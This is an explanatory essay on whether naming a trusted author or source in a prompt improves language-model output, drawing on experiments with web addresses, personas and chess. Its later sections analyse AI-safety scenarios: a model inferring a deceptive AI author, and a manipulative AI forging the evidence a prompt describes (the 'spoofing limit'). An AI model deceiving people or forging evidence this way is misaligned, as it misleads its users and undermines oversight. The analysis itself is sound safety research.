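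The experiments also leave out institutions, and Grover's perplexity scores don't isolate the effect of an outlet's name. A test could have the model report events that several newspapers had covered, writing about each event under each newspaper's name, and ask readers or a classifier to match the reports to the newspapers. House style may be easier to imitate than a blogger's habits, because many people have to follow it. But much of what readers recognise in a journal comes from editors rejecting papers, and a model's imitation of an accepted paper has not been through that selection.

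### Did the person agree to it?

Dennett knew what the researchers' questions were for when he answered them, but the writers named by Grammarly, a company that sells writing software, had no such choice. In August 2025 it introduced "Expert Review", which offered suggestions under the names of writers and scientists, including Stephen King, Neil deGrasse Tyson and the late Carl Sagan. Hiltzik (2026) explains in his *Los Angeles Times* column, *Why an AI firm known for fighting plagiarism has real authors*, that AI produced the suggestions from the experts' published work. Users had to click through for more detail to learn that the experts had only "inspired" the advice.

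Grammarly at first let experts opt out by email. According to The Decoder's *Grammarly's AI writing tips claim inspiration from experts who never agreed*, an executive at its parent company, Superhuman, said the feature had never been presented as directly involving the experts. But in Google Docs, the suggestions looked like comments from real users. Grammarly suspended the feature in March 2026 and apologised. The journalist Julia Angwin filed a class action on the day of the suspension. Tech Times' *Grammarly Faces $5M Lawsuit After AI 'Expert Review' Feature Used Writers' Names* (2026) reports that the complaint relies on a California law against using a person's name or likeness commercially without consent.

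Using a writer's name is a separate matter from copying their work or style. Chakrabarty and colleagues note that copyright protects an author's expression but not their style. The complaint against Grammarly concerns the use of names to promote and sell a product. A researcher who types Marsh's name into a private prompt is not doing that, but publishing the result under her name without permission would be impersonation, and could misrepresent her even if the style were perfect. Angwin objects in her suit that Grammarly attributed advice to writers who might disagree with it.

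## Does naming an expert or a trusted source make the output better?

A model could write a note under Helen Marsh's name that reads exactly like her work but gives wrong information about naps. Few researchers have tested whether a real expert's name makes a model's text more accurate or more skilful. Most of the evidence comes from cues similar to a byline: web addresses, instructions to use a trusted source, job titles and the headers of chess games.

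### What a name can change

A base model's training data contain good and bad writing on most subjects, and a name can shift weight towards the good. Suppose that careful writers answer a question about sleep correctly 80% of the time and careless writers 50%. (These numbers are invented.) If an unsigned page gives careful writers a weight of 0.3, an answer sampled from the model should be right 59% of the time. If Marsh's name raises that weight to 0.9, the figure becomes 77%. For two groups of writers, the improvement is

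gain = (w′ − w) × (q₁ − q₂)

where w and w′ are the careful writers' weights without and with the name, and q₁ and q₂ are the accuracy of careful and careless writers.

Naming a writer doesn't make the model more capable. Even if the model assigned 100% probability to a careful writer, its accuracy would rise only to 80%, and only if it had learned enough about sleep to predict what careful writers would answer. Otherwise, the model may use their vocabulary without matching their accuracy.

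The formula also shows that a name should make little or no difference if the question is easy enough that careful and careless writers would answer it equally well, if the rest of the page already makes it nearly certain that the writer is careful, or if the model never learned to connect the name with careful work.

All this assumes that a program samples answers at random. If it always takes the most probable answer, the result is closer to a vote among the possible writers. Suppose 60% of them would give the right answer and the rest would scatter over several wrong ones. The most probable answer is already right, so raising the 60% to 90% changes nothing. Naming one expert could even hurt on a question that she gets wrong and most people get right.

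### Trusted addresses in a base model

The most direct evidence on base models comes from Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. They trained two models of 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of web text. They trained the first on the documents alone. For the second, they placed each document's web domain above its text for the first 90% of training, then used the documents alone.

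The researchers then invented an address to suit each of ten question-answering tests, such as www.factquizmaster.com for a test of elementary science, and put it at the top of the prompt. They did not try several addresses and keep the best. With the addresses, the average score rose from 55.7% to 55.8% for the ordinary model and from 56.7% to 57.2% for the model trained with addresses. Even the larger gain is modest, given one training run per model and 1,000 questions per test.

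Those prompts also contained five worked examples, which already showed the model what kind of page it was continuing. Without the examples, the address made more difference. These are the scores of the model trained with addresses, in per cent:

| Address in the prompt | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| boards.4chan.org | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
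| www.factmonster.com | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |

On CommonsenseQA, prompts with the address of the trivia site Factmonster scored 7.3 points higher than prompts with the address of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts. Some of the smaller differences could be chance. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from trust. Factmonster's address suggests a page of questions with correct answers, which is the format of the test. The invented quiz site had no reputation, so only the words in its address could have helped.

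Gao and colleagues also sampled 4,096 passages from each model, with and without Wikipedia's address, and used a classifier to score them for toxicity. The address lowered toxicity in both models, though more in the one trained with addresses. A trusted address therefore changed the ordinary model's tone, but it hardly affected the model's test scores.

A byline may have an advantage over a web address because it usually appears in the text itself, so an ordinary base model has had the chance to learn what follows it. However, a person's name appears on far fewer pages than Wikipedia's address does, and this experiment did not include any names.

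### Instructions to a chat model

Researchers have tested chat models more often. An early example is *According to* (Weller, Marone and colleagues, 2023), which asked whether an instruction to rely on Wikipedia makes a model quote it more. The team measured quoting as the share of 25-character strings in an answer that appear verbatim in Wikipedia. They tested ChatGPT with a range of sentences added after each question. Here are some of the results on two sets of factual questions, Natural Questions and TriviaQA:

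| Added after the question | Quoting, Natural Questions | Accuracy, Natural Questions | Accuracy, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.8 | 32.9 | 77.8 |
| "Answer according to Wikipedia." | 34.3 | 34.8 | 78.8 |
| Use only information attributable to Wikipedia | 37.0 | 33.9 | 76.6 |
| A claim to be an expert Wikipedia editor | 33.0 | 30.2 | 73.2 |
| Use information from Reddit | 26.5 | 31.6 | 75.8 |

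The named source clearly affected how much the model quoted, but its effect on accuracy was small and inconsistent. The instruction that produced the most quoting on Natural Questions raised accuracy by a point there but lowered it by a point on TriviaQA. An instruction to use PubMed, a database of medical papers, raised accuracy on two medical tests by 0.7 and 1.4 points, and one to use the American tax code raised accuracy on tax cases by 3 points.

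Answers with more quoting were less likely to contain fabrications, though a genuine quotation can still be the wrong answer. When Weller and colleagues checked samples of 50 answers by hand, they found made-up content in 20% of those with the least quoting and 6% of those with the most.

Accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 4.6 points with the prompt most like an author prompt, which added the sentence "As an expert editor for Wikipedia, I am confident in the following answer". One possible reason is that Wikipedia articles don't contain such sentences. A statement of expertise and confidence is at least as likely to come from someone arguing on a forum.

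In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) also found that asking models to play experts lowered their accuracy. They gave six instruction-tuned and reasoning models descriptions of experts, such as a mathematician or a programmer. The descriptions came in three lengths, and none named a real person. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with the shortest description and 66.3% with the longest.

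On open-ended tasks, which another language model marked out of ten, long personas raised the marks for extracting information by 0.65 and for science by 0.60, but lowered those for coding by 0.65. Hu and colleagues attribute the gains to structure and tone, and say that the science persona added no new knowledge. In the models trained on reasoning, every persona raised the marks for reasoning, coding and science, whatever its field. A persona that matched the task was little or no better than an unrelated one, so the extra text probably mattered more than the expertise.

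They attribute the lower exam scores to the persona putting the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recalling facts. This is a guess, because they measured scores and not what happened inside the models. The models they name, including Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, are also small by 2026 standards.

### Why base and chat models may differ

Post-training already raises the formula's weight on correct, well-organised answers, which leaves an expert's name little to add. A base model continuing an unlabelled question could be predicting text from a textbook, a quiz or a confused student, so a name can change its output more.

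A base model continues a document, but a chat model told that it is an expert is playing a role, so it may copy how people expect an expert to sound.

Weller and colleagues found that an instruction to use Wikipedia roughly doubled quoting in FLAN-T5, which had been trained to follow instructions, but barely changed it in a version of T5 that had not. This shows that the instruction needed instruction tuning to work, but not that base models ignore sources. Wikipedia articles rarely begin by telling someone how to answer, so a fair test would have given T5 a page laid out like a Wikipedia article.

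The results for chat models, good or bad, are therefore weak evidence about author prompts. Of the base models, only the two in Gao and colleagues' study were suitably tested, and that test used web addresses rather than author names.

### Grandmasters in the header

Chess offers a cleaner test because a chess engine can evaluate every move and a game record usually includes the players' names. In the standard notation, a record starts with a header that lists these names, the players' Elo ratings and the result, followed by the moves. A beginner might have an Elo rating of 500, and a top professional over 2,800. A model trained on many such records can play by predicting the next move in an unfinished one.

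In September 2023, people found that OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct plays chess rather well this way. The model completes text and has no chat training, but OpenAI had tuned it to follow instructions, so it falls between a base model and a chat model.

In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) gave a language model a header for a chess game between Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen, rated 2900 and 2800. He wrote that these details matter "not that much", but said he had not tested the model without them.

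Mathieu Acher's *Debunking the Chessboard* comes closer to such a test. Acher had the model play 439 games against the chess engine Stockfish, set to various reduced strengths. Most games began with a header for a world championship match between Carlsen, rated 2885, and Ian Nepomniachtchi, rated 2812. In 99 games, the header described a tournament in Rennes between "MVL, Magnus" and "Ivanchuk, Ian", rated 2737 and 2612. With illegal moves counted as losses, the model's estimated rating was 1742 with the first header and 1752 with the second.

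The real champions' names evidently gave the model no large advantage. The test could have missed a moderate one, because with 99 games chance alone can shift an estimate by several dozen points. More importantly, the comparison never included weak players. Both headers list very high ratings, and even the invented names are based on those of grandmasters: "MVL" is the usual abbreviation for Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, and Vasyl Ivanchuk was among the world's best for decades. Acher's result suggests that one set of strong credentials is about as good as another, but it provides little evidence about how strong credentials compare with none.

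The model also played about a thousand points below the level in its header. It evidently could not predict Carlsen's moves well enough to play like him, and naming him could not give it that ability.

Whether the model sampled moves at random or always played the most probable one made far more difference than the names. Its rating fell from 1742 at temperature zero to 1519 at a temperature of 0.8, which allows less probable moves. This drop is expected from the voting argument, since each individual blunder is improbable.

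The header also gave the result as a win for White. The model's most common illegal move by far was "1-0", the notation for White's victory, which it nearly always wrote while playing Black. Acher wondered whether this was a kind of resignation, because Black was usually losing badly by then. The result in the header could also have encouraged it.

The model's training data might explain why the names mattered so little. A blog post, *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, quotes OpenAI as writing that the chess games in GPT-4's pre-training data were all by players rated 1800 or higher. The quotation does not establish that the same was true of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. If it was, nearly every game the model learned from was played by competent players, so there was little weak play for a grandmaster header to steer it away from.

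Stating a chess rating in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the model uses it. *ChessGPT* (2023) describes a language model for chess whose moves scored about the same whatever rating the prompt gave. The researchers suspected that the model had learned an average way of playing and applied it at every level.

Later chess models make the rating harder to ignore. Allie, the model in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), receives both players' ratings before the first move. Each arrives as a blend of two learned signals, one for weak play and one for strong play. For a player with rating *k*, the blend is

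e(k) = γ × e(weak) + (1 − γ) × e(strong), where γ = (3000 − k) / 2500

At a rating of 500 the signal is entirely "weak", at 3000 it is entirely "strong", and at 1750 it is an equal mixture of the two. Similar ratings therefore give similar signals, whereas "1799" and "1801" in a text prompt are just different strings of digits. Authors' names have no such scale, so a base model has to learn the quality of each author's work from whatever pages mention them.

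The moves are evidence about the players, and they can outweigh the names in the header. Carlini began a game between "Kasparov" and "Carlsen" with the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White brings out the king on the second move. The model replied with the same terrible move for Black. This was a sensible prediction, because real players often respond to the Bongcloud by copying it.

Carlini then gave the model chess puzzles in which the same position had been reached through different moves. It solved half as many when the earlier moves were legal but absurd. The model might have inferred that the players were weak and predicted weak play, or, as Carlini notes, the strange sequence might have made it track the board less accurately. Either way, a muddled opening paragraph could weaken the output even with Marsh's name above it.

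Chat training generally made chess worse. Acher told the chat version of GPT-4 that it was a "professional, top international grand-master chess player", and its estimated rating was 1305, against 1696 for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct over all its games with Stockfish. He didn't run GPT-4 without the title, so the title may have helped or hurt. According to the same blog post on chess weirdness, the writer Dynomight later worked extensively on the prompt and got GPT-4o to play almost as well as the older completion model. The ability had survived chat training, but it took the right kind of text to bring it out.

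### How far from the training data?

The models in these experiments produced trivia answers, encyclopedia sentences and chess moves, all of which resembled text they had seen in training. The AI safety proposal sometimes requires text much less like the training data. In 2022 John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued on LessWrong that imitation helps mainly when the desired text is close to the training data, and that no prompt can make a GPT-type model output what people would write in a different world.

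A commenter objected that much of the training data already describes worlds other than the present one, because it includes fiction, historical texts and mistaken texts. The commenter suggested asking for a post by a researcher who has spent thirty years in a stable, research-friendly environment. Such prompts were clumsy at the time, but the commenter expected larger models and better techniques to improve them.

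Wentworth replied that people in our world wrote all of that fiction, so a story about research in a safer world shows what today's author imagines such researchers would write. People ask the model because today's authors don't know what those researchers would write.

The commenter then put the disagreement in terms of context. A model might treat "A LessWrong post from a researcher in 2050" as the start of a story and follow the conventions of fiction, or treat it as a real post and extrapolate from current research. No one can set this interpretation directly, but the commenter thought that enough prompting would come close to doing so.

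Wentworth accepted that a model could plausibly learn how LessWrong posts change over time, since they span a range of dates, and extend the trend to 2050. But he did not accept that, if AI is about to take over in our world, a model could extrapolate to a world where it isn't. All the training data comes from our world, so a model can't learn from it how writing from the safer world differs. He allowed one exception, a prompt containing a program that simulates researchers in a safe environment, but anyone able to write that program would already know how to predict the researchers without the model.

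Wentworth's argument is strongest for features that never vary in the training data, and much weaker when the features vary but the wanted combination has never occurred. The training data include writing by researchers with thirty years of secure employment and by researchers on one-year contracts, so a model could learn something about how the two groups write and apply it to a subject on which only the second group has published. The argument is harder to answer when the request concerns a civilisation that took a different course. Hubinger and colleagues' tests, in which a model often rejected newspaper excerpts with future dates, also suggest that models don't automatically adopt his opponent's favourable interpretation.

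A note by Marsh on naps easily passes Wentworth's test, because sleep researchers, research notes and naps appear in the training data in many combinations. But by the same reasoning, the result should be about as good as the notes sleep researchers already write.

### A researcher's best days

Ordinary expert work could still be valuable. Hubinger and colleagues aim for tasks that are only "slightly superhuman", judging each task separately. In one of their examples, the prompt shows a researcher starting a project, and the model predicts what an observer would see a year later.

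A more modest plan would need only one researcher and no imagined year. Suppose Marsh has 12 excellent days in a working year of 240. A model that reliably wrote what she writes on those days could match her year's best output in 12 runs and then continue. It would produce more than she does without exceeding her ability. The model could learn from her published work, which mostly excludes her worst drafts.

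Repeated runs of this plan may return the same idea in different words, so 240 outputs may contain fewer than 240 ideas. An excellent paper also rests on months of experiments, and a model that writes the results section without running them has invented the data. The plan suits work that can be done entirely in writing, such as criticising a study's design or checking an argument. Even then, published writing records the conclusions of good thinking and often omits the failed attempts, so a model could learn to imitate the writing without being able to do the thinking.

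The prompt must also indicate that the text is among the named writer's better work. It can do this only through visible signs, such as a prize or a place in a volume of selected papers, and these depend on fashion and luck as well as quality. Claiming too much may make the byline less believable.

Finally, somebody has to recognise the good outputs, or nobody will know whether the name helped. If one unsigned draft in fifty is excellent, and one in ten under Marsh's name, a reader will go through ten drafts on average instead of fifty to find an excellent one. That is much less reading, but the same reader could also get excellent drafts without the name by generating five times as many.

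Researchers could start testing the plan by giving new study designs with known flaws to a base model whose training data is published. The model would write critiques on pages identical except for the byline, which would name Marsh, a less accomplished colleague in the same field, an invented person, or no one. Expert readers, unaware of the byline, would count the distinct flaws that each set of critiques correctly identifies. Marsh would review the same designs herself on several days, so that researchers could compare the model's critiques with both her best and her average work. If the critiques under her name identified no more flaws than those under her colleague's, the model would be supplying the field's general knowledge under either name.

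A chess version would be easier to run. One of the test prompts in *UniMaia* (2026), a chess model that takes written descriptions of the players, changes only the ratings and keeps both usernames, the date and the time control fixed. Researchers could do the same with an ordinary base model, giving Carlsen's name a rating of 900 and an unknown player's name a rating of 2850. An engine would then score the moves, and thousands of games would be enough to detect the effect that Acher's 99 games might have missed.

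## Why would a model doubt the byline when the text is unusually good?

Nobody would question Helen Marsh's byline on a modest note about naps, but her colleagues would be suspicious if it appeared on a complete and correct theory of why animals sleep. The theory should have a similar effect on a good predictor. The model's "doubt" is a shift in the author it infers, which doesn't require it to hold an opinion about the byline. It gives less weight to Marsh and more to other writers who might have put her name on the page, so the next sentence becomes more like theirs.

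### How a name can end up on a page

At least six explanations fit a page with Marsh's name on it.

| Explanation | How the name got there | What the model would predict next |
|---|---|---|
| Own work | Marsh wrote the note. | More of her note, including her kind of mistake |
| AI ghostwriting | An AI wrote it, and Marsh published it as hers. | An AI system's reasoning and prose, perhaps with her edits |
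| Impersonation | A person or an AI used her name without her consent. | Whatever serves the impersonator |
| Fabricated byline | Somebody invented a researcher called Helen Marsh. | Text by the inventor, who may know little about sleep |
| Fiction or parody | A novelist or a joker wrote it. | A plot twist or a punchline |
| Test prompt | Somebody wrote the page to see how a model would continue it. | More instructions, or a model's answer |

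A fabricated byline is very unlikely for Marsh, because the training data contain sixty of her papers. It is much more plausible for Alice, the invented researcher in *Conditioning Generative Models*, whom no other document mentions.

An AI can contribute some or all of a text published under a person's name. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well AI models recognise who wrote something, treats a document's ideas and its prose separately, since a person may have supplied both, either or neither. The mathematician Johannes Schmitt made finer distinctions, labelling every paragraph of one paper as written by a human or by an AI, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*. The proofs came from GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and Claude wrote some of the text, which a reader could not have learned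 from Schmitt's name alone.

Fiction becomes a better explanation when the details of a page don't fit together. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a video that subtly breaks the laws of physics, which a model might treat as a scene from an animated film. They also expect a very improbable page to look like a prompt. People publish prompts together with models' answers, so a model that accurately predicts internet text could treat the page as part of a collection of prompts and answers.

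### Bayes' rule with invented numbers

Write *h* for one of the explanations. The probability that *h* is true and that the text appears is P(h) × P(text | h), where both factors already take the byline into account. Adding these products for all the explanations gives the total probability of the text. Each explanation's share of that total is its probability once the text has appeared:

P(h | text) = P(h) × P(text | h) / Σₖ P(k) × P(text | k)

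This is Bayes' rule. P(h) is the prior, the probability of explanation h before anyone has seen the text. P(text | h) is the likelihood, the probability of a text like this if h is true.

Suppose the model assigns these prior probabilities to a note dated 2026 with Marsh's name on it: 0.95 that she wrote it, 0.045 that an AI ghostwrote it, and 0.005 that it is an impersonation or fabrication. The numbers are invented, and the example leaves out fiction and test prompts. Now compare a good note, of the kind Marsh writes one time in ten, with an extraordinary one that solves a problem her whole field has failed to solve.

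| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of good note | Probability after good note | Likelihood of extraordinary note | Probability after extraordinary note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own work | 0.95 | 0.1 | 90.5% | 0.000001 | 1.0% |
| AI ghostwriting | 0.045 | 0.2 | 8.6% | 0.001 | 46.9% |
| Impersonation or fabrication | 0.005 | 0.2 | 1.0% | 0.01 | 52.1% |

For the good note, the three products are 0.095, 0.009 and 0.001. They add up to 0.105, so Marsh's share is 0.095/0.105, or about 90%. For the extraordinary note, the products are 0.00000095, 0.000045 and 0.00005, and her share is about 1%.

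The extraordinary note is unlikely under every explanation. Even the impersonators in this example produce one only once in a hundred attempts. But that is 10,000 times as often as Marsh does, so they are more likely than she is to have written it, even though their prior is 190 times smaller than hers.

The point at which Marsh loses her majority follows from the priors. Let *R* be the rivals' average likelihood, weighted by their priors, divided by Marsh's own likelihood. She keeps a majority as long as 0.95 is greater than 0.05 × *R*, so *R* has to be less than 19. Her exact share is

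P(own work | text) = 19 / (19 + R)

The rivals are on average twice as likely as Marsh to write the good note, so the probability that she wrote it is 19/21, or 90%. They are 1,900 times as likely to write the extraordinary one, so the probability that she wrote that is 19/1,919, or 1%. Her probability falls to 50% when *R* equals the prior odds on the byline. If a model began with 99% confidence in Marsh, her probability would stay above 50% until *R* reached 99.

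### When the doubt comes in

If the prompt contains only Marsh's name and the top of a research note, the model starts from the priors. In the example, about one note in ten would be good and about one in 10,400 would be extraordinary. Someone generating a few dozen notes would therefore read ordinary ones, nearly all of them predictions of what Marsh would write. The model would doubt the byline only if something made the text less ordinary.

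#### Claiming a breakthrough

A note's heading can describe it as a complete theory of sleep even if the note doesn't contain one. The easiest explanation of such a heading is that Marsh has overreached, as researchers sometimes do. That explanation is consistent with the byline, but it leads the model to predict a mistaken theory. The heading also makes fiction more likely, since a novelist can easily describe a discovery that nobody has made.

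The user might try to rule out a mistake by adding evidence to the prompt, such as a statement that three laboratories have confirmed every prediction of the theory. But if Marsh was very unlikely to have written a correct theory, this evidence would also make her a less likely author. Once the prompt has ruled out the innocent explanations for an inflated claim, the remaining possibilities are that Marsh made a real breakthrough, that a capable AI made it, or that a skilled forger faked the confirmation.

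Hubinger and colleagues add that users should not prompt for more than the model can produce. If the model cannot produce a correct theory of sleep, claiming that the text contains one still makes the model assign more probability to an AI author, and the user gains nothing.

#### Keeping the best of many samples

A reader can cause the same shift without changing the prompt. If the reader generated a million notes from the plain prompt and kept only the extraordinary ones, about 96 would remain, and on average only one of them would be a prediction of Marsh's own work.

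*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an essay from July 2022, examines this kind of selection. A quantilizer ranks the outputs of a trusted source and returns a random one from the top fraction *q*. If *q* is 0.1, it picks from the best tenth. Sampling a model 1/*q* times and keeping the best result does roughly the same thing.

The essay imagines doing this with a model that writes as a good and very capable biologist. A brilliant plan found through stricter selection could come from the same biologist on the best day of their life, from a biologist so gifted that no such person is likely to exist, or from a deceptive AI posing as a gifted human biologist.

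Mild selection can raise the share of text by other authors only to a limited extent. If a fraction *a* of all outputs come from authors other than Marsh, and only the best fraction *q* is kept, then those authors wrote at most *a*/*q* of the kept outputs, a limit reached when all their outputs are selected. In the example, where *a* is 5%, keeping the best tenth ensures that others wrote no more than half of what remains. Keeping the best twentieth provides no such assurance, because the limit is then 100%. The actual share may still be far lower, as it was for the good notes, but that depends on who writes the best text.

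An improbable prompt is also a form of selection. Asking for a page that would turn up once in a million samples restricts the model as severely as generating a million samples and keeping only one.

Even without ranking, generating many samples makes it more likely that at least one has an AI author. Hubinger and colleagues point out that if each run has a probability *p* of predicting a deceptive AI, we can expect to see one after about 1/*p* runs. This assumes that the runs are independent. If the model is already certain whether such an AI exists in the situation it is predicting, all the runs share the same answer, and more runs add little risk.

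#### Continuing at length

A model treats its own sentences as evidence about who is writing, but this need not undermine the byline. A model that sampled perfectly from its own mixture would write as Marsh in 95 runs out of 100, and in most of those runs the probability it gives her would rise as the note grew longer.

Actual models are imperfect imitators. Suppose each page the model writes is 1.2 times as typical of an AI imitating Marsh as of Marsh herself. One page makes little difference, but the factors multiply, and after 17 pages their product is about 22, above the threshold of 19. Here the doubt comes from a series of small flaws, so it could grow even if the text were mediocre.

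Whether the model's doubt grows depends on whether it is better at imitating human text or at recognising its own imitations. Hubinger and colleagues reason that a model that is better at imitating should have no trouble. They suspect that recognition is usually easier, because many things are easier to check than to produce, such as the factors of a very large number. They also include a machine-written article that ends by crediting "an AI writer".

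Putting finished output into a new prompt is riskier. If the model writes a year's worth of Marsh's research and the user presents all of it as already done, the next prompt describes a year's work that appeared overnight. Each repetition makes the history in the prompt less probable for a human.

### From chess in 1990 to mathematics in 2026

How good a text has to be before it suggests an AI author depends on what people and machines can do at the time. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with chess. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game was most likely played by two exceptional human players, but by 2022, a sufficiently strong game had almost certainly come from a machine.

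They expect the same to happen with written work, for two reasons that correspond to the two factors in Bayes' rule. The prior probability that an AI wrote any given page rises as AI systems publish more text, and the likelihood that an AI would produce something brilliant rises as those systems improve.

Mathematics went through such a change within about a year. Schmitt reported on a single open problem, which he described as the first GPT-5 had solved without human help. Storyboard18's *OpenAI’s latest model shows breakthroughs in solving longstanding math problems* described AI systems helping to solve several problems from the collection of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, but said they could not yet conduct mathematical research from start to finish. At that stage, it was still easy to believe that the mathematician named on a major proof had written it.

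On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an AI had solved the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It is one of seven such problems, each of which has carried a $1 million reward since 2000. Mint's *OpenAI says it has solved a millennium prize problem* called the result the most significant advance yet in a year of remarkable progress.

Four weeks later OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the same unnamed model. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the manuscripts cover at least 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had set, in fields from algebra to probability. The Navier–Stokes solution had taken the model 88 hours. An average result in the new batch took about as much computing power as three hours of reasoning by the models OpenAI sells.

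One manuscript concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. In Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich says that a human who had done this would receive "an instant Fields Medal", the highest honour in mathematics. A few years ago, a reader who found the manuscript under an unknown name would have suspected an error or a genius. By October 2026, the reader would also have to ask which AI system had written it.

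The success rate of 372 in 4,000, about 9%, cannot be used directly as a likelihood in Bayes' rule, because OpenAI chose the problems and has not said which ones the model failed to solve. Only 127 of the solutions come with a formal proof that a computer can check. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that many of the results still lack independent verification and that OpenAI expects some of the unchecked proofs may contain errors.

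Formal checking can leave questions open. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen found that the formal Navier–Stokes proof does not match the paper it accompanies, though Hansen thinks the formal version does reflect a solution. On 26 October OpenAI claimed three more major results, but it withheld the longest proof, of 1,147 pages, while a committee of physicists considered what to do with it.

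Even if every claim holds up, a single great result may be weak evidence about who wrote it. Human mathematicians were close to solving the Navier–Stokes problem themselves. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Martin Hairer, a mathematician in Lausanne, says everyone agreed that it would be the next Millennium problem to be solved. A proof signed by one of the leading groups would therefore have been quite believable, but hundreds of solutions across unrelated fields, published in one day under one person's name, would not be.

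Style is also evidence of who wrote a text. The Navier–Stokes manuscript is 166 pages long and so dense that another mathematician told NPR it was "not written for humans". The same proof, written clearly and patiently, would point less strongly to an AI, or at least suggest that a person had rewritten it.

The boundary probably moves more slowly in Marsh's field, because a new finding about naps requires people to sleep in a laboratory, while a proof can come from reasoning alone. An AI could ghostwrite the report, but somebody would still have to run the experiment.

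The boundary that matters for an author prompt is the one the model learned. The Olmo 3 base models came out in November 2025, so their training data contains no reports of the October manuscripts. Talkie was trained on text published before 1931, which gives it no basis for predicting that a language model wrote a brilliant page. It would have to predict a genius, a fraud or a work of fiction. But a model with recent training data could extrapolate. Hubinger and colleagues argue that it could, as people can, give some probability to an AI more capable than any in its data.

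People already make this kind of inference, and they can be wrong. Desai and colleagues recount that the eventual winner of the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize was accused of using AI and later cleared of misconduct.

### The spoofing limit

A user who fears that the model has inferred an AI author might keep adding evidence that Marsh wrote the text, such as a news report about her discovery, signed endorsements or a photograph of her at her desk. This evidence rules out other authors who could not have forged it, but not an AI that could have forged all of it.

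*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, an essay from September 2022, works out the consequences. Suppose the model gives a prior probability *s* to a world in which a manipulative AI already controls what appears on the page, and suppose that such an AI would make the world match whatever the prompt describes. Let *x* be the probability that the same things would happen naturally, without the AI. The probability of the AI, given the prompt, is then

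P(AI | prompt) = s / (s + (1 − s) × x)

The essay states this in terms of odds: the prompt multiplies the odds of a manipulative AI by 1/*x*. Here is the result for an invented prior of one in 100,000:

| Natural probability of what the prompt describes | Probability of a manipulative AI |
|---|---|
| 1 (certain) | 0.001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99% |

Since *x* cannot exceed 1, the result can never be lower than *s*, which is the spoofing limit. Every endorsement the user adds would certainly appear if an AI were forging the evidence, but might not appear otherwise, so more evidence cannot lower the probability that an AI is forging it. Once the prompt describes something less likely than *s*, forgery becomes the better explanation.

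Again, the model's probabilities are the ones that matter. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a user may think an event fairly likely while the model, which may have better information, assigns it almost no probability. The user would then cross the limit without noticing.

The essay also derives a rule that such a prompt is worse than none if it asks for something less probable than the odds of a manipulative AI multiplied by the odds that some other plan would succeed. If the odds of the AI are 1:1,000 and the other plan's odds of success are 1:4, the threshold is one in 4,000. A prompt that improbable would raise the odds of the AI to 4:1, leaving a 20% chance that the output is genuine, the same as the other plan's chance of success. The essay advises staying well above this threshold because no one can estimate such small probabilities with confidence.

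The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the forging AI knows which evidence people will put in their prompts, can produce it, and wants to. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that if the AI would match the prompt only some of the time, the prompt can describe something correspondingly less probable before forgery becomes the better explanation. If the AI would match it one time in a hundred, for instance, the prompt could describe something a hundred times less probable.

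No forger can match every prompt, either. One user might write that Marsh won a prize in 2024 and another that she did not, and they cannot both be true. A forger would have to guess which prompts were worth preparing for. It might well prepare for a celebrated solution to a problem many people want help with, but it would have little reason to prepare for a dull note on naps. A dull note is therefore evidence against a forger, and the limit does not apply.

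### Do trusted names attract impersonators?

Someone who wants people to believe a false text will prefer a trusted name. This suggests that a famous byline might be less reliable than an obscure one, and that naming a respected researcher could backfire.

The chance that a byline is fake depends on the share of texts under that name that are fake, not just the number. If a famous scientist has published 600 genuine notes and impersonators have added 30, about 5% of the notes are fake. If an obscure scientist has published six and a prankster has added one, there are fewer fakes but the share is higher, about 14%.

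A famous scientist is also more likely to produce something extraordinary, which makes the byline more credible. If a more famous colleague of Marsh's in the worked example attracts ten times as much impersonation, the prior for impersonation rises to 0.05 and the prior for the colleague's own work falls to 0.905. The colleague's byline on an extraordinary note is then as credible as Marsh's if the colleague is about six times as likely as Marsh to write one. If the colleague is a hundred times as likely, the own-work share rises from 1% to about 14%.

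Familiar authors are also harder to imitate undetected, because a model that has seen a lot of someone's writing has more to compare a forgery with. Desai and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to name the writers of anonymous texts. It named the right writer for 92% of stories by authors it had said it knew well, but for fewer than 2% of texts by people it had said it did not know at all. Opus 5.5 is a post-trained model and was asked directly, so the result may not carry over to a base model continuing a prompt.

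Another weakness of the argument is that most people who borrow a trusted name do so because their own text would not succeed without it. If most impersonation is poor work, a brilliant note is evidence against impersonation. A human with a real theory of sleep would also have good reason to take credit for it under their own name.

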